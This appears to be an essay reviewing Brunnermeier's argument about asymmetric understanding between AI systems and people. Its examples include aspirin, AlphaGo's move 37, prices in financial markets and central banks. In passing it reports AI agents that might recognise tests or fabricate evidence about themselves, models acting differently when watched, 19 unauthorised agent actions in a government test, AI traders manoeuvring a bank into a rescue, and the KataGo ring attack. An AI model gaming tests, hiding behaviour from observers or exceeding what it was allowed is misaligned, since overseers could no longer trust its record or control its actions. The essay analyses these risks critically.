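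With asymmetric understanding, the better-informed side acts on concepts that the other side doesn't have, so there may be nothing it could say that would help. This differs from the usual problem in economics, where one person knows more facts than another. A used-car seller may know that the gearbox is faulty when the buyer doesn't, but both know what a gearbox is, and a mechanic could tell the buyer about the fault.

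Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a question. Suppose a person's model of some domain is M, and M′ is any correct model with more detail. She understands the domain, for that question, if the answers a that the two models give are always close enough:

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

Here i is any change in circumstances that the question covers, and ε is the largest error she can accept. In other words, no deeper explanation would change her answer by an amount that matters. By this definition, doctors understood aspirin as a painkiller long before John Vane discovered its mechanism in 1971, because his discovery didn't change how they prescribed it for pain. It did matter for other questions, because the research that followed helped doctors choose the low doses they now use to prevent blood clots.

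London uses aspirin to argue that doctors can rely on tests of a drug without an explanation of how it works. Brunnermeier agrees about aspirin but points out that a drug doesn't adapt to the people who test it or fabricate evidence about itself. An AI agent might do both, so a good test record is weaker evidence about an agent that can recognise a test. This seems to limit London's argument, and Durán and Jongsma's too, although it matters much less for a program that only reads X-rays than for one that trades or negotiates.

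His main example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move for a mistake. Understanding was asymmetric, because AlphaGo understood the position while the experts misread AlphaGo. The asymmetry ended once the experts worked out what the move was for.

Brunnermeier expects asymmetric understanding to make prices in financial markets harder to interpret. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, uninformed traders can infer something from a high price because they know roughly how informed traders behave. If inscrutable programs do most of the trading, people can no longer infer the information behind a price. Brunnermeier thinks this would make index funds less attractive, since their owners rely on prices without doing research. That doesn't quite follow, because index funds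 don't try to interpret prices.

Central banks would also be at a disadvantage, because an AI trader can study every speech and decision a bank has made, while the bank can't read the trader's strategy. AI traders might even manoeuvre the bank into rescuing them. Brunnermeier therefore suggests separate markets for human traders, simple and strict rules, and less openness about what a central bank will do. Where the bank has to be unpredictable, it should make truly random choices, because an AI could work out any hidden pattern.

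All of these claims about markets and central banks are arguments, and Brunnermeier presents no data of his own. He calls the policy part of his paper speculative and describes the scenario as extreme but worth preparing for. The measurements he cites come from other researchers and support only parts of his case. Some models behaved differently when they had signs that someone was watching, in experiments designed to provoke that behaviour. In one British government test, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In another study, simple learning programs coordinated their trading more than language models did. None of these results shows that an AI can predict people better than people can predict it.

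There is some evidence for half of that claim. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' models did in nearly every experiment. But these were simple laboratory tasks, and the participants weren't trying to outwit anyone.

The other half of the claim, that people systematically misread capable AI systems, is harder to establish. Go provides both an example and a counterexample. In the counterexample, a researcher who had learned the ring attack could predict that KataGo would fail to defend against it, even while KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed close to 100%. Brunnermeier writes that researchers still have to develop, among other things, a measure of the gap between what AI systems understand and what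 society understands.
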